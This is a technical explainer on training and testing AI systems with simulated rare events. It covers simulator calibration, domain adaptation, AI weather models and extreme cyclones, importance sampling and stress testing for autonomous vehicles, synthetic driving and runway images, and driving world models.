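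Suppose *b* is 0.75 metres, *h* is 0.6 metres and *μ* is 0.9. Then *b*/*h* is 1.25, and a simulator based on these formulas would label every turn as safe from tipping. But a real car leans outwards on its suspension, and a quick swerve back can add to the lean, so it may tip at a speed where the rigid car would only slide. DNV notes that real cars are more complex than this calculation. A label that is exact for the simulated car might therefore be wrong for a real one.

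### Calibration and the error that remains

Engineers reduce such errors by calibration, which means choosing the simulator's unknown settings so that its output matches measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced the standard statistical framework. In its simplest form,

*y* = *η*(*x*, *θ*) + *δ*(*x*) + *ε*

Here *y* is a measurement taken under conditions *x*, and *η* is the simulator's output. The parameters *θ* are fixed quantities that nobody can measure directly, such as the stiffness of a joint. The discrepancy *δ*(*x*) is the simulator's systematic error when *θ* has its best value, and *ε* is random measurement noise. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the effect of *ε* but leaves *δ* unchanged.

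If the engineer leaves *δ* out, calibration shifts the parameters to compensate for the simulator's error. *Bayesian calibration of inexact computer models* (Plumlee, 2017) gives the example of a falling ball and a simulator that ignores air resistance. In the simulator, the ball falls *v*₀*t* + ½*gt*² in *t* seconds. The true ball starts at 1 m/s with *g* = 10 m/s², and drag slows it. The table compares the distances fallen, taking Plumlee's numbers as metres and seconds.

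| Time | True ball | Simulator with the true *v*₀ and *g* | Simulator fitted to the first second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1.57 | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| 1 second | 4.48 | 6.00 | 4.48 |
| 4 seconds | 25.5 | 84.0 | 50.2 |

To match the true distances at half a second and one second, the simulator needs *v*₀ = 1.8 and *g* = 5.4, so gravity is about half its real value. The error stays below 10 centimetres throughout the first second, but after four seconds the simulated object has fallen almost twice as far as the real one.

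Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate *δ* along with *θ*, so that *θ* is not forced to absorb the error. They represent *δ* by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that favours smooth ones. The estimated correction follows the data close to the measurements, but far from them a Gaussian process in its usual form returns to a correction of zero, with a wider margin of uncertainty. With the true *v*₀ and *g*, the ball simulator needs a correction of 1.5 metres after one second and 58.5 metres after four. Nothing in the first second of data indicates that the correction will grow so large, and an uncertainty margin based on those data could easily be too narrow.

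Measurements also don't show how much of the error comes from *θ* and how much from *δ*, a problem that *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) calls non-identifiability. In the ball example, gravity of 5.4 with almost no discrepancy fits the first second about as well as gravity of 10 with a growing discrepancy, but their predictions may differ after that. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends measuring several outputs or operating conditions to tell the two explanations apart.

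Extreme conditions pose a further problem because they can involve processes that hardly matter in ordinary ones. A tyre pushes water aside at moderate speeds on a damp road, but at high speed on a flooded road it can ride up on the water and lose contact with the surface. If engineers fitted a correction for tyre grip on damp roads, it would not account for this. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) describes an epidemic simulator that kept predicting infections after the real epidemic had died out. Field data up to week 42 revealed the error, which measurements from the weeks of rapid growth could not have shown directly.

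When engineers know what a simulator leaves out, adding it to the equations is safer than fitting a correction. If the ball simulator included drag, they could estimate the drag coefficient from the first second and use it to predict the fourth, because the same law applies throughout. When they don't know what is missing, they can generate training data with many plausible versions of *δ*, but the spread of those versions is also an assumption.

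### Adapting from a calibrated simulator

Unsupervised adaptation may reduce the error that remains after calibration. In the radar study, Wang and colleagues first calibrated the simulated antenna to match their device, but they list several remaining differences. The true shape of the radar pulse is unknown because manufacturers seldom specify it fully. The simulation is two-dimensional, omits reflections from the sides of the soil container, and treats each layer as uniform with a smooth boundary.

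They then trained networks on labelled simulated scans and unlabelled real ones, starting from DANN, the standard form of adversarial alignment. They made two additions:

- A further network has to reconstruct the radar signal from the aligned features, so that alignment does not discard physical information.
- The system estimates permittivity first, then conductivity, then depth. After each estimate it discards the simulated scans that do not match, which removes many combinations that do not occur in the target soil.

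In a field test, they scanned bare soil 100 times a day for 11 days, with rain on the fourth day. The table shows how well the estimated permittivity agreed with a sensor in the soil. RMSE is the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight.

| Training | Correlation, calibrated simulator | RMSE | Correlation, uncalibrated simulator | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scans only | 0.892 | 1.9 | 0.471 | 4.1 |
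| DANN | 0.922 | 2.2 | 0.822 | 4.1 |
| One property at a time | 0.978 | 0.8 | 0.945 | 10.6 |
| One at a time, with reconstruction | 0.987 | 1.2 | 0.663 | 4.8 |

Calibrating the simulator reduced the error more than adaptation did. Training only on scans from the calibrated simulator gave a smaller error than any adapted network trained with the uncalibrated one. Every network trained on the uncalibrated simulator did worse than guessing the mean measured permittivity, 8.0, every day, which would have given an RMSE of about 3.2.

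Wang and colleagues rank the methods by correlation, reasoning that a simple linear correction can remove a constant offset. But fitting that correction requires measured moisture values from the site, which are the target labels that unsupervised adaptation is supposed to do without. Without them, predictions can have large errors despite a high correlation. In the third row, the correlation is 0.945 but the RMSE is 10.6, although the true values ranged only from 3.9 to 14.3.

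The results also varied with the ground cover. Under wood chips, DANN lowered the correlation from 0.827 to 0.678, while the best of the new methods raised it to 0.975. Under leaves, the best new method reached 0.835. A different version performed best on each of the three surfaces, so a developer without labels would not have known which to use. In the laboratory test on bare soil, the researchers scored the networks on only five specimens, and the adapted networks had already trained on unlabelled scans of them. All the tests used a metal plate under the soil to strengthen the echo, which limits their relevance to open country.

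In *Towards Reducing Data Acquisition and Labeling for Defect Detection using Simulated Data*, Kemeter, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023) studied the detection of structural damage in X-ray images of aluminium car wheels. Their data included 8,500 simulated images with over 35,000 defects and 2,386 real images with over 12,000. A detector trained only on the simulated images found over 90% of the defects in simulated images but at most 11% in real ones. The simulated images have smoother grey tones than the real ones, and the spokes are in slightly different positions.

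The researchers then used unlabelled real images to adapt a detector through adversarial alignment. The table gives average recall, the percentage of defects found, averaged over a range of thresholds for how much the predicted box must overlap the defect.

| Share of real images used in training | Real images only, all labelled | Simulation and unlabelled real images | Simulation and real images, a few labelled |
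|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.1 | 25.1 | 27.1 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 34.3 | 42.6 |
| 70% | 51.1 | 35.9 | 44.2 |

Unlabelled images partly replaced labelled ones. Using half of the real images without labels gave about the same recall as using a tenth of them with labels. This can save money, but the best unsupervised detector still missed about 64% of the defects, far too many for a safety check. None of the real images showed a flawless wheel, so the experiment could not measure how often a detector would reject a good one.

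### A weather model without strong storms

The wheel detector had examples of defects to learn from. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model has no examples of the dangerous cases. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is too rare to appear in the training data.

Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and can repeat the step to forecast further ahead. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every sample that contained a tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5 anywhere in the world. For other versions, they removed only the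 samples with such storms in the North Atlantic, or only those with such storms in the western Pacific. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Category 3 begins at sustained winds of 178 km/h and Category 5 at 252 km/h, so the test storms were much stronger than any in the second version's training data.

All versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the version trained without strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 cyclones. On its website, envfluids, the research group describes this as a failure to extrapolate to storms stronger than any in the training set. A global average would not have revealed the failure, because cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid points in a global climate simulation. In principle, a physics-based forecast does not have this limitation, because it solves the same equations for weak and strong storms, although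 its resolution and approximations still matter.

The networks trained without strong storms from one ocean still showed some ability to predict them there when their training data included strong storms from another, presumably because cyclones form in much the same way in both. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same effect for the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024. Such transfer between regions is encouraging for simulated data, since it suggests that an example need not come from the target region to be useful, although it still has to be as extreme as the event being predicted.

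Newer models generally do better on cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI models with the physics-based forecasts of ECMWF, the European weather centre. An AI model called FGN forecast the storm's position better for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 in the comparison. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, underestimated the strongest winds, and the physics-based forecasts were closer. One likely reason is that ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds. Both models were trained further on more accurate data, yet their wind speeds remained close to those in ERA5.

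These models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success does not contradict the experiment with FourCastNet. Evidence on record-breaking weather is mixed. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports the result in its title. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found AI forecasts more informative in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. Its score measures how useful a forecast could be after statistical correction, so a model that always predicts extreme heat a few degrees too low can score well if it still ranks the hottest days correctly. Forecasters would have to make that correction before issuing a warning, and they may have few or no past cases to base it on for a record event.

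Better observations can help models forecast storms that are rare in the training data but not absent from it. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on global weather data and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as forecasts leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event.

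### Simulating storms that have not happened

Examples of storms stronger than any on record have to come from a model. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm and search for a small change in the initial weather that would have made it far more dangerous. Their weather model is differentiable, so they can calculate how each initial value affects the outcome and adjust all the values together by gradient descent.

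They applied this to Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The target was a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west in 2012 and struck the US East Coast. Small changes to Fiona's starting conditions produced a storm with a similar path and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, which indicates a more intense storm. The method gave similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Hakim and Agrawal name training data as one possible use.

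Such a storm is only as credible as the weather model that computes it. If that model is itself a neural network, it may fail on storms missing from its training data, as FourCastNet did. Gradient descent could also exploit an error in the model, since it makes whatever changes bring the outcome closer to the target.

*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses PlaSim, a physics-based climate model, together with an AI emulator that approximates it faster. In rare-event sampling, researchers run many copies of a simulation, duplicate those heading towards an extreme and stop some of the others. They weight each copy to account for this, which gives them both examples of the extreme and an estimate of how often it would occur in the simulated climate. Errors in the climate model still affect the results. For example, a coarse grid blurs the narrow core of a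 cyclone, where the winds are strongest.

Researchers could extend the cyclone experiment to test simulated storms directly as training data. They could add simulated storms to the training set from which Sun and colleagues removed the real ones, retrain the network, and measure whether its forecasts of the 20 real Category 5 storms improve.

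## Producing rare cases and training on them

An engineer with a simulator has to decide which situations to simulate. Sampling them at random, as often as they occur in real driving, wastes almost all of the computing time because most driving is uneventful. Engineers therefore write dangerous scenarios by hand, make dangerous behaviour more probable in simulated traffic, search for situations in which a particular system fails, or edit a hazard into a recording of ordinary driving.

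Writing scenarios by hand is the most direct method. An expert describes a situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and a program varies a few quantities, such as the pedestrian's speed and distance from the car. *RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set built around 13 types of hazard, including jaywalking pedestrians, sudden cut-ins and oncoming cars in the wrong lane. A list like this contains only hazards that someone thought of, and engineers need other data to know how often each one occurs.

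### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events common in the simulation and then corrects for this, so the engineer can still estimate how often a system would fail in natural traffic. If a test *x* has probability *P*(*x*) in natural traffic and the simulator produces it with probability *q*(*x*), the estimate from *n* simulated tests is

failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) Σ fail(*x*ᵢ) · *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

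where fail(*x*) is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio is the same weight that corrects for covariate shift in training, with simulated traffic as the source and natural traffic as the target.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in 1 of every 10,000 natural tests, and the car under test crashes in a tenth of those cases. Its crash rate is then 1 in 100,000. If the simulator produces the cut-in in half of all tests, 1,000 tests contain about 50 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 1 in 100,000. Observing 50 crashes in natural traffic would take five million tests.

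The estimate is correct on average only if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every natural test that can end in a crash. Even then, a kind of crash that the engineer did not make more common can distort the estimate. A test without a cut-in has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2, so a single crash of another kind among the 1,000 tests would raise the estimate about 200-fold.

In traffic with many vehicles, the weight is a product of one ratio for each action of each vehicle. A thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this by having nearly all vehicles behave naturally nearly all the time, so that nearly all the ratios are exactly 1.

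The same group then trained a neural network to choose when to intervene. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes this system, in which the network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which improves a network by trial and error, made no progress on a related task because so few moments of driving involve any danger. The network learned the task after the group removed the harmless moments, which made up over 99% of the training data.

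The table shows the number of tests needed to estimate a car's crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. For the last two rows, a real car drove on closed tracks and reacted to virtual vehicles from a traffic simulator.

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
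| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The test-track figures for natural traffic must be calculations, since nobody could drive 25 million tests. For the two-lane highway, Feng and colleagues simulated both natural and adversarial traffic. The car crashed in 0.32% of adversarial tests, about 20,000 times as often as in natural ones. The speed-up is only a tenth of that because the adversarial crashes are weighted unevenly and so carry less information. Adversarial testing needed about 290 crashes to reach this precision, while natural testing needs about 30. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those in natural traffic, within the precision of the experiment.

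The method can also underestimate the crash rate, which makes a car look safer than it is. This happened when Feng and colleagues let the network collect its training data with its own current settings instead of a fixed rule. Even a correct estimate describes only the car's performance in the traffic model, which they fitted to recorded driving. The model varied the surrounding vehicles and the road layout but not the weather. The study also measured only how quickly engineers can test a car, and left training a car on the simulated crashes and near misses for later work.

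### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way in which a particular system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that some failure is almost always possible, because an oncoming driver can swerve into the car's lane at the last moment. A crash like that gives the developer little to fix. The method therefore searches for the sequence of disturbances *x*₁, *x*₂, … that ends in a failure and has the largest product

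*p*(*x*₁|*s*₁) · *p*(*x*₂|*s*₂) · …

where *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation at step *t*. A disturbance can be a gust of wind, a sensor error or another person's movement, and the engineer supplies its probability *p* from expert knowledge or data.

A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the disturbances and receives a reward:

- at each step, the logarithm of the disturbance's probability;
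- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus;
- at the end of a run without one, minus the distance by which the system avoided failure.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product, so a higher total means a more probable sequence. Suppose an oncoming car swerves with probability 10⁻⁹, while a sensor fails to detect a pedestrian three times in a row with probability 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. The natural logarithms are −20.7 and −13.8, so with a bonus of 100 for a crash, the two crashes score 79.3 and 86.2, and the sensor failure ranks higher. An uneventful run in which the car passes 5 metres from the pedestrian scores about −5. The bonus has to be large because without it, this run would score higher than both crashes.

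The algorithm can also choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances themselves, so testers don't need access to the system's internal state. Lee and colleagues used this version on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, which they received as compiled software. They reported the most probable near-collisions to its developers. A variant runs an old and a new system in parallel and searches for cases where only the new one fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the approach to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning produced more probable failures than the earlier tree search, with less computation.

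The method has several drawbacks as a source of training data. It returns one probable failure, or a few similar ones, and does not estimate how often the system fails. Failing to find a crash does not prove that none exists. The result is specific to the system under test, so developers have to repeat the search after retraining. A recording of a crash shows the car's mistake but not the correct action, which is the label needed for training.

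### Editing recorded scenes

Real recordings avoid much of the appearance gap. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from a very large set of recorded drives so that the selection both resembles everyday driving and covers high-risk situations. This works only for situations someone has recorded. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) instead turns ordinary recordings into near-collisions, starting from nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving with six cameras per car.

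1. A program reconstructs a recorded scene as a three-dimensional model in which each vehicle is a separate object.
2. It picks a point that the camera car will reach 5 to 15 seconds later, and another vehicle from the scene that can get there by road.
3. It times that vehicle to arrive together with the camera car. The path that the human driver actually took now leads to a collision.
4. It computes an escape path by steering or braking, which becomes the training label, and rejects the scene if no escape exists.
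5. It renders new camera images, and an image-restoration network repairs visible defects. Automatic checks and a human inspector discard the failures.

The first steps produced a feasible collision course in 979 of 1,060 attempts on 53 recordings. The researchers selected 259 of these for variety and kept 188 after quality control. Reconstructing a scene took about an hour, and generating each further scenario from it took about three minutes.

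All the threats are vehicles, so the set contains no child running into the road. The escape paths come from a planning algorithm that does not fully model how a car moves. The mix of hazards depends on where the program could fit a vehicle into the scene rather than on how often such hazards occur in traffic.

### Correcting for oversampling

A classifier overestimates the probability of hazards if they are more common in its training data than in reality. If the proportion of hazards in the training data is known, a developer can correct this with Bayes' rule. For example, if hazards make up 20% of the training data but 0.1% of real cases, and the classifier gives an image a hazard probability of 0.5, the corrected probability is about 0.004.

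1. In the training data, the odds of a hazard before seeing the image are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.
2. A prediction of 0.5 means odds of 1 after seeing it. The image is therefore 1/0.25 = 4 times as probable in a hazard as in an ordinary scene.
3. In reality, the odds before seeing the image are 0.001/0.999, or about 0.001.
4. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 0.004, which is a probability of 0.004/1.004, or about 0.4%.

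A raw prediction of 0.99 becomes only 28% after correction, and the corrected probability passes 50% only when the raw prediction exceeds 0.996. A low probability can still justify braking. If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the corrected probability exceeds about 0.1%, which corresponds to a raw prediction of 0.2.

The correction leaves the ranking of images unchanged, so oversampling helps only if it improves the model's ranking. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested this for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Rebalancing the training data did not improve the ranking, but it made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome, and the overestimation grew as that outcome became rarer. If a model overestimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous,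 patients could be sent to specialized surgery too soon. The rebalanced models also had worse calibration slopes, which indicate whether predictions are too extreme. The Bayes correction cannot fix a wrong slope, because it multiplies all the odds by the same factor.

*Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a paper on deaths after cardiac surgery, cites a similar finding for other algorithms. Resampling sometimes appeared to improve how well they ranked patients by risk, but it often left them predicting too many events. These studies rebalanced existing patient records. Simulation can add situations that the records lack, so it may improve the ranking where rebalancing does not. However, the overestimation remains.

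The correction also assumes that hazards look the same in training and in reality. Suppose a visual cue appears in 80% of simulated hazards, 8% of real hazards and 1% of ordinary scenes. The classifier learns that the cue is 80 times as likely in a hazard as in an ordinary scene, but the true ratio is 8. For a real image with the cue, the corrected probability of a hazard is 7.4%, while the true probability is 0.8%. Without the cue, the corrected probability is 0.02% and the true one is 0.09%. The first estimate is too high and the second too low, so no adjustment for class frequency can fix both.

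In the extreme case, all the hazards in the training set are simulated and all the ordinary scenes are real. The classifier can then separate the classes by detecting signs of computer graphics, and it will give real hazards a low probability, which the correction lowers further. Simulating ordinary scenes as well makes this shortcut less useful. The developer needs some real hazards to test whether this has worked.

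### Runways by night

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, tested whether simulated night images can replace real ones. Their detector draws a box around the runway in pictures taken from an approaching aircraft. The real training set had 1,000 daytime images from 19 airports. The synthetic set had 10,000 images, half of them at night, of 199 airports in a commercial flight simulator. They tested the detectors on 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight other airports.

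The score is average precision, which rises when a detector finds more runways, places the boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. Its maximum is 100.

| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal shares at each step | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, in equal shares, with feature alignment | 67.5 | 43.8 |

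The synthetic images nearly tripled the night score, although it stayed more than 20 points below the day score in every mixed version. The darkness in the images may not account for all of the gain, because the synthetic set also included 180 airports that the real set lacked. Chigot and colleagues also trained detectors on synthetic day images alone, but they give no night score for them. In the day tests of those detectors, random mixing scored 65.3.

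### Hard driving scenes from a simulator

Xiao and colleagues trained driving models on 28,130 real samples from nuScenes, with and without 47,553 samples from the CARLA simulator. The simulated set contained the 13 types of hazard and ordinary driving, with far more night, rain and turns than the real set. The models predict the car's path over the next three seconds and were tested on real nuScenes recordings. The error is the average distance between the predicted path and the path the human driver took. Easy scenes are those by day, in sunshine or on straight roads, and hard scenes are those at night, in rain or with turns.

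| Model | Easy, real data only | Easy, with simulation | Hard, real data only | Hard, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.78 m | 0.76 m | 0.88 m | 0.87 m |
| General image-and-text model | 1.00 m | 0.91 m | 1.23 m | 1.14 m |
| RoboTron-Sim | 0.61 m | 0.55 m | 1.29 m | 0.67 m |

For VAD, an established driving model, the simulated data made almost no difference. RoboTron-Sim is the general model with two additions: a line of text giving the city and whether the scene is real or simulated, and a small network that supplies the position and optics of each camera. The simulated data cut its error on hard scenes by almost half and its collision rate on them from 1.77% to 0.96%. Part of this improvement made up for a weaker start, since its error on hard scenes was 47% higher than VAD's with real data alone, but it was 23% lower than VAD's once simulated data was added.

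On NAVSIM, a separate driving benchmark, the simulated data raised RoboTron-Sim's score by just one point, from 84.6 to 85.6.

These results do not show whether the model handles the 13 hazards better. Xiao and colleagues scored it on night, rain and turns, and show the hazards only in pictures of selected scenes. The tests are also open-loop, so the car never acts on the model's predictions. The collision rate therefore measures how often a predicted path would have hit something in the recording, where other road users cannot react to that path.

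### Bad weather made from clear images

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, turned labelled photographs of clear days into images of fog, rain, snow and night. They used the CARLA simulator to render the same traffic scenes in different conditions and trained a translation network on the matching pairs of images. In some versions, they first made the simulated images more realistic with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They then applied the trained network to real clear-day photographs and kept the original labels.

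The tests used real images from ACDC, a driving dataset that covers all of these conditions. The table gives the mIoU for a segmentation network, averaged over ten runs. "Simple edits" means darkening, blurring, changing colours and painting on fog or raindrops, without a simulator or trained generator. The third row adds the generated images to the simple edits.

| Training images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Clear |
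|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 | 78.6 |
| Clear and simple edits | 83.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 60.6 | 78.2 |
| Clear, simple edits and generated images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 60.5 | 81.7 |
| Clear and real bad weather | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 | 78.8 |

Shapiro and colleagues report a gain of 2.7 points at night over training on clear images, but the simple edits alone gave 2.8. In rain the generated images lowered the score slightly, and in fog and snow they changed it by less than a tenth of a point. Their only clear benefit over simple edits was on clear-weather images, where they added 3.5 points.

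Object detection gave similar results. Adding simple edits gave an average precision of 32.5 across all conditions, and the best translated images gave 33.0. Both versions with diffusion scored slightly lower than the simple edits, at 32.2 and 32.3. Training directly on the CARLA images gave 29.9, and one combination of CARLA and diffusion images gave 20.6. Real images of bad weather raised the score to 36.4.

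A further experiment gives weak evidence that the generated images taught the detector little about any particular condition. Shapiro and colleagues trained the detector on one generated condition at a time. Night images gave the best score in fog, fog images the best in rain, and rain images the best at night. With real images, the matching condition gave the best score in rain, in snow and at night. But real fog images gave the lowest score in fog, so the generated fog images' failure to give the best score there does not show that they looked unrealistic. The scores for the generated sets also differ by at most two points, so their order may be due to chance.

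### Training on edited near-collisions

Theocharous and colleagues further trained two existing driving models, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 of their edited scenarios. SparseDrive selects from a fixed list of 18 typical paths, none of which came from emergency manoeuvres, so the researchers added nine evasive paths from the edited scenes.

They tested the models in NeuroNCAP, which puts a model in control of a simulated car on a collision course. The tests are closed-loop, so each action changes what the cameras show next. Like CriticalScenes, NeuroNCAP renders its images from reconstructions of nuScenes scenes, but it uses different software. The table gives the percentage of each model's 2,000 tests that ended in a collision. Its last column gives the path error after three seconds on real recordings of ordinary driving.

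| Model | All collisions | Frontal | Stationary | Side | Ordinary path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 66.7 | 90.2 | 33.1 | 76.8 | 1.77 m |
| UniAD, after training | 65.2 | 94.0 | 23.1 | 78.4 | 1.73 m |
| SparseDrive, original | 52.7 | 69.0 | 56.3 | 32.8 | 0.95 m |
| SparseDrive, with extra paths only | 57.0 | 74.0 | 61.0 | 36.0 | not reported |
| SparseDrive, with extra paths and training | 28.2 | 50.6 | 19.7 | 14.4 | 1.62 m |

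SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half. The extra paths alone made it worse, so the gain came from the training. The researchers did not report a version trained further on real scenes alone, which would have isolated the effect of the edited ones. They kept the version from the second of five training rounds because its closed-loop performance peaked there. If they measured that peak on NeuroNCAP, the only closed-loop test they describe, the 28.2% figure is somewhat optimistic.

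UniAD changed little. Its drop of 1.5 points is about one standard error for two sets of 2,000 independent tests, and frontal and side collisions became slightly more common. Yet on 20 held-out edited scenarios, UniAD's open-loop path error fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres, while SparseDrive's rose from 2.0 to 2.4 metres. Anyone relying on the open-loop test would therefore have concluded that the wrong model had succeeded, which is a reason to treat RoboTron-Sim's open-loop gains with caution. Theocharous and colleagues suspect that UniAD gained less because it has no list of paths to which they could add evasive ones, but they did not test this.

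### Comparing the experiments

None of these four experiments shows that training on a synthetic hazard improves performance on real recordings of that hazard. The experiments on runways, hard driving scenes and bad weather used real test images of difficult conditions rather than dangerous events, while CriticalScenes tested performance in rendered scenes of dangerous events.

All of these methods needed real data. Adding 1,000 real runway images improved the runway detector's score by nine points by day but didn't help at night. Even the version trained only on synthetic runways had started from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. RoboTron-Sim's average error was 1.24 metres with simulation alone, 0.72 metres with all the real data and no simulation, and 0.67 metres with simulation plus a quarter of the real data. The bad-weather method used labelled clear images from ACDC and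 20 unlabelled images from each condition to match colours. UniAD and SparseDrive had already been trained on nuScenes, and were then trained further on a mix of 3,789 edited frames and 4,031 real ones.

Performance on ordinary cases did not suffer in the runway and bad-weather experiments. RoboTron-Sim improved on ordinary cases, but less than it could have. Xiao and colleagues also made a simulated set with scenes in the same proportions as nuScenes. Compared with that set, the one with extra hard cases gave a lower error on hard scenes (0.67 metres against 1.07) but a slightly higher one on easy scenes (0.55 against 0.52). The trade-off was much worse for SparseDrive, whose path error in ordinary driving rose by 70%. A safe path can differ from the human driver's, so the error alone does not prove that SparseDrive drove worse, but its open-loop collision rate after three seconds also rose,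 from 0.23% to 0.34%.

Adaptation helped in some experiments but not in others. For runways, feature alignment raised the score by 0.4 points at night compared with random mixing, but lowered it by 1.6 in the daytime-only experiment. RoboTron-Sim depended on its two additions, because the same simulated data reduced the general model's error on hard scenes by only 9 centimetres. Both methods learned from labelled real images, so neither is evidence for unsupervised adaptation. In the bad-weather experiments, translation made the simulator useful, but the results were barely better than those from simple edits.

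CriticalScenes used no adaptation algorithm because its images come from real recordings. Aligning their features with those of ordinary driving could even have done harm, because alignment works poorly when class frequencies differ between datasets.

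## Data from generative models

Generative models are fitted to recordings rather than built from known laws, as scientific models are. A generative model fitted to golf shots recorded on Earth therefore has no gravity setting that an engineer could change to simulate the Moon. However, generative models can reproduce things that nobody can write equations for, such as the look of a wet street at dusk or the way pedestrians hesitate at a kerb.

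### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes a recorded image *x*₀ with random noise *ε*:

*x*ₜ = √*a* · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

When *a* is close to 1, the image is almost clean, and when *a* is close to 0, it is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and a description of the scene, such as "rainy night", and predicts *ε*. Training minimizes the squared error of that prediction.

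To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and the two steps repeat, often a few dozen times, until a clean image remains. To make the result follow the description more closely, the program can run the network with and without it, getting predictions *v* and *u*, and use

*u* + *w*(*v* − *u*)

With *w* above 1, this exaggerates whatever the description changes. The images then match it better but vary less.

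A developer who needs labels can also generate images with a fixed layout. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes a system called SynDiff-AD that generates images for conditions that are scarce in driving datasets, such as rainy nights. An additional control network keeps each image consistent with existing labels for the positions of the road, cars and people, so nobody has to label the new image. As with image translation, the labels are correct only if the generator keeps to the layout.

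### Driving world models

A single image is enough to train a detector, but testing a driving system requires a scene that responds to what the car does. A driving world model generates such a scene piece by piece:

1. It compresses the most recent camera images into a compact code.
2. It receives the car's next action, and optionally a text description or a map with the positions of other road users.
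3. It predicts the code for the next moment.
4. A decoder turns this code into new camera images and, in some systems, lidar data, which are distances measured with a laser.
5. The driving system reacts to the new images, and the process repeats.

Each prediction depends on earlier ones, so errors accumulate. Zeng and Dong list the typical failures in long scenes: objects vanish, the views from different cameras disagree, and vehicles move in impossible ways. One cause is that developers train the models on short clips but use them for long scenes.

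A vanished object is a serious fault in a safety test because it can remove the hazard. At 24 frames per second, a one-minute scene has 1,440 frames. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a hidden pedestrian at each frame, the pedestrian would still exist after a minute in only 24% of scenes.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, announced a world model adapted from Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). Genie 3 is a general world model by Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes from text. According to the abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, Genie 3 runs in real time at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes.

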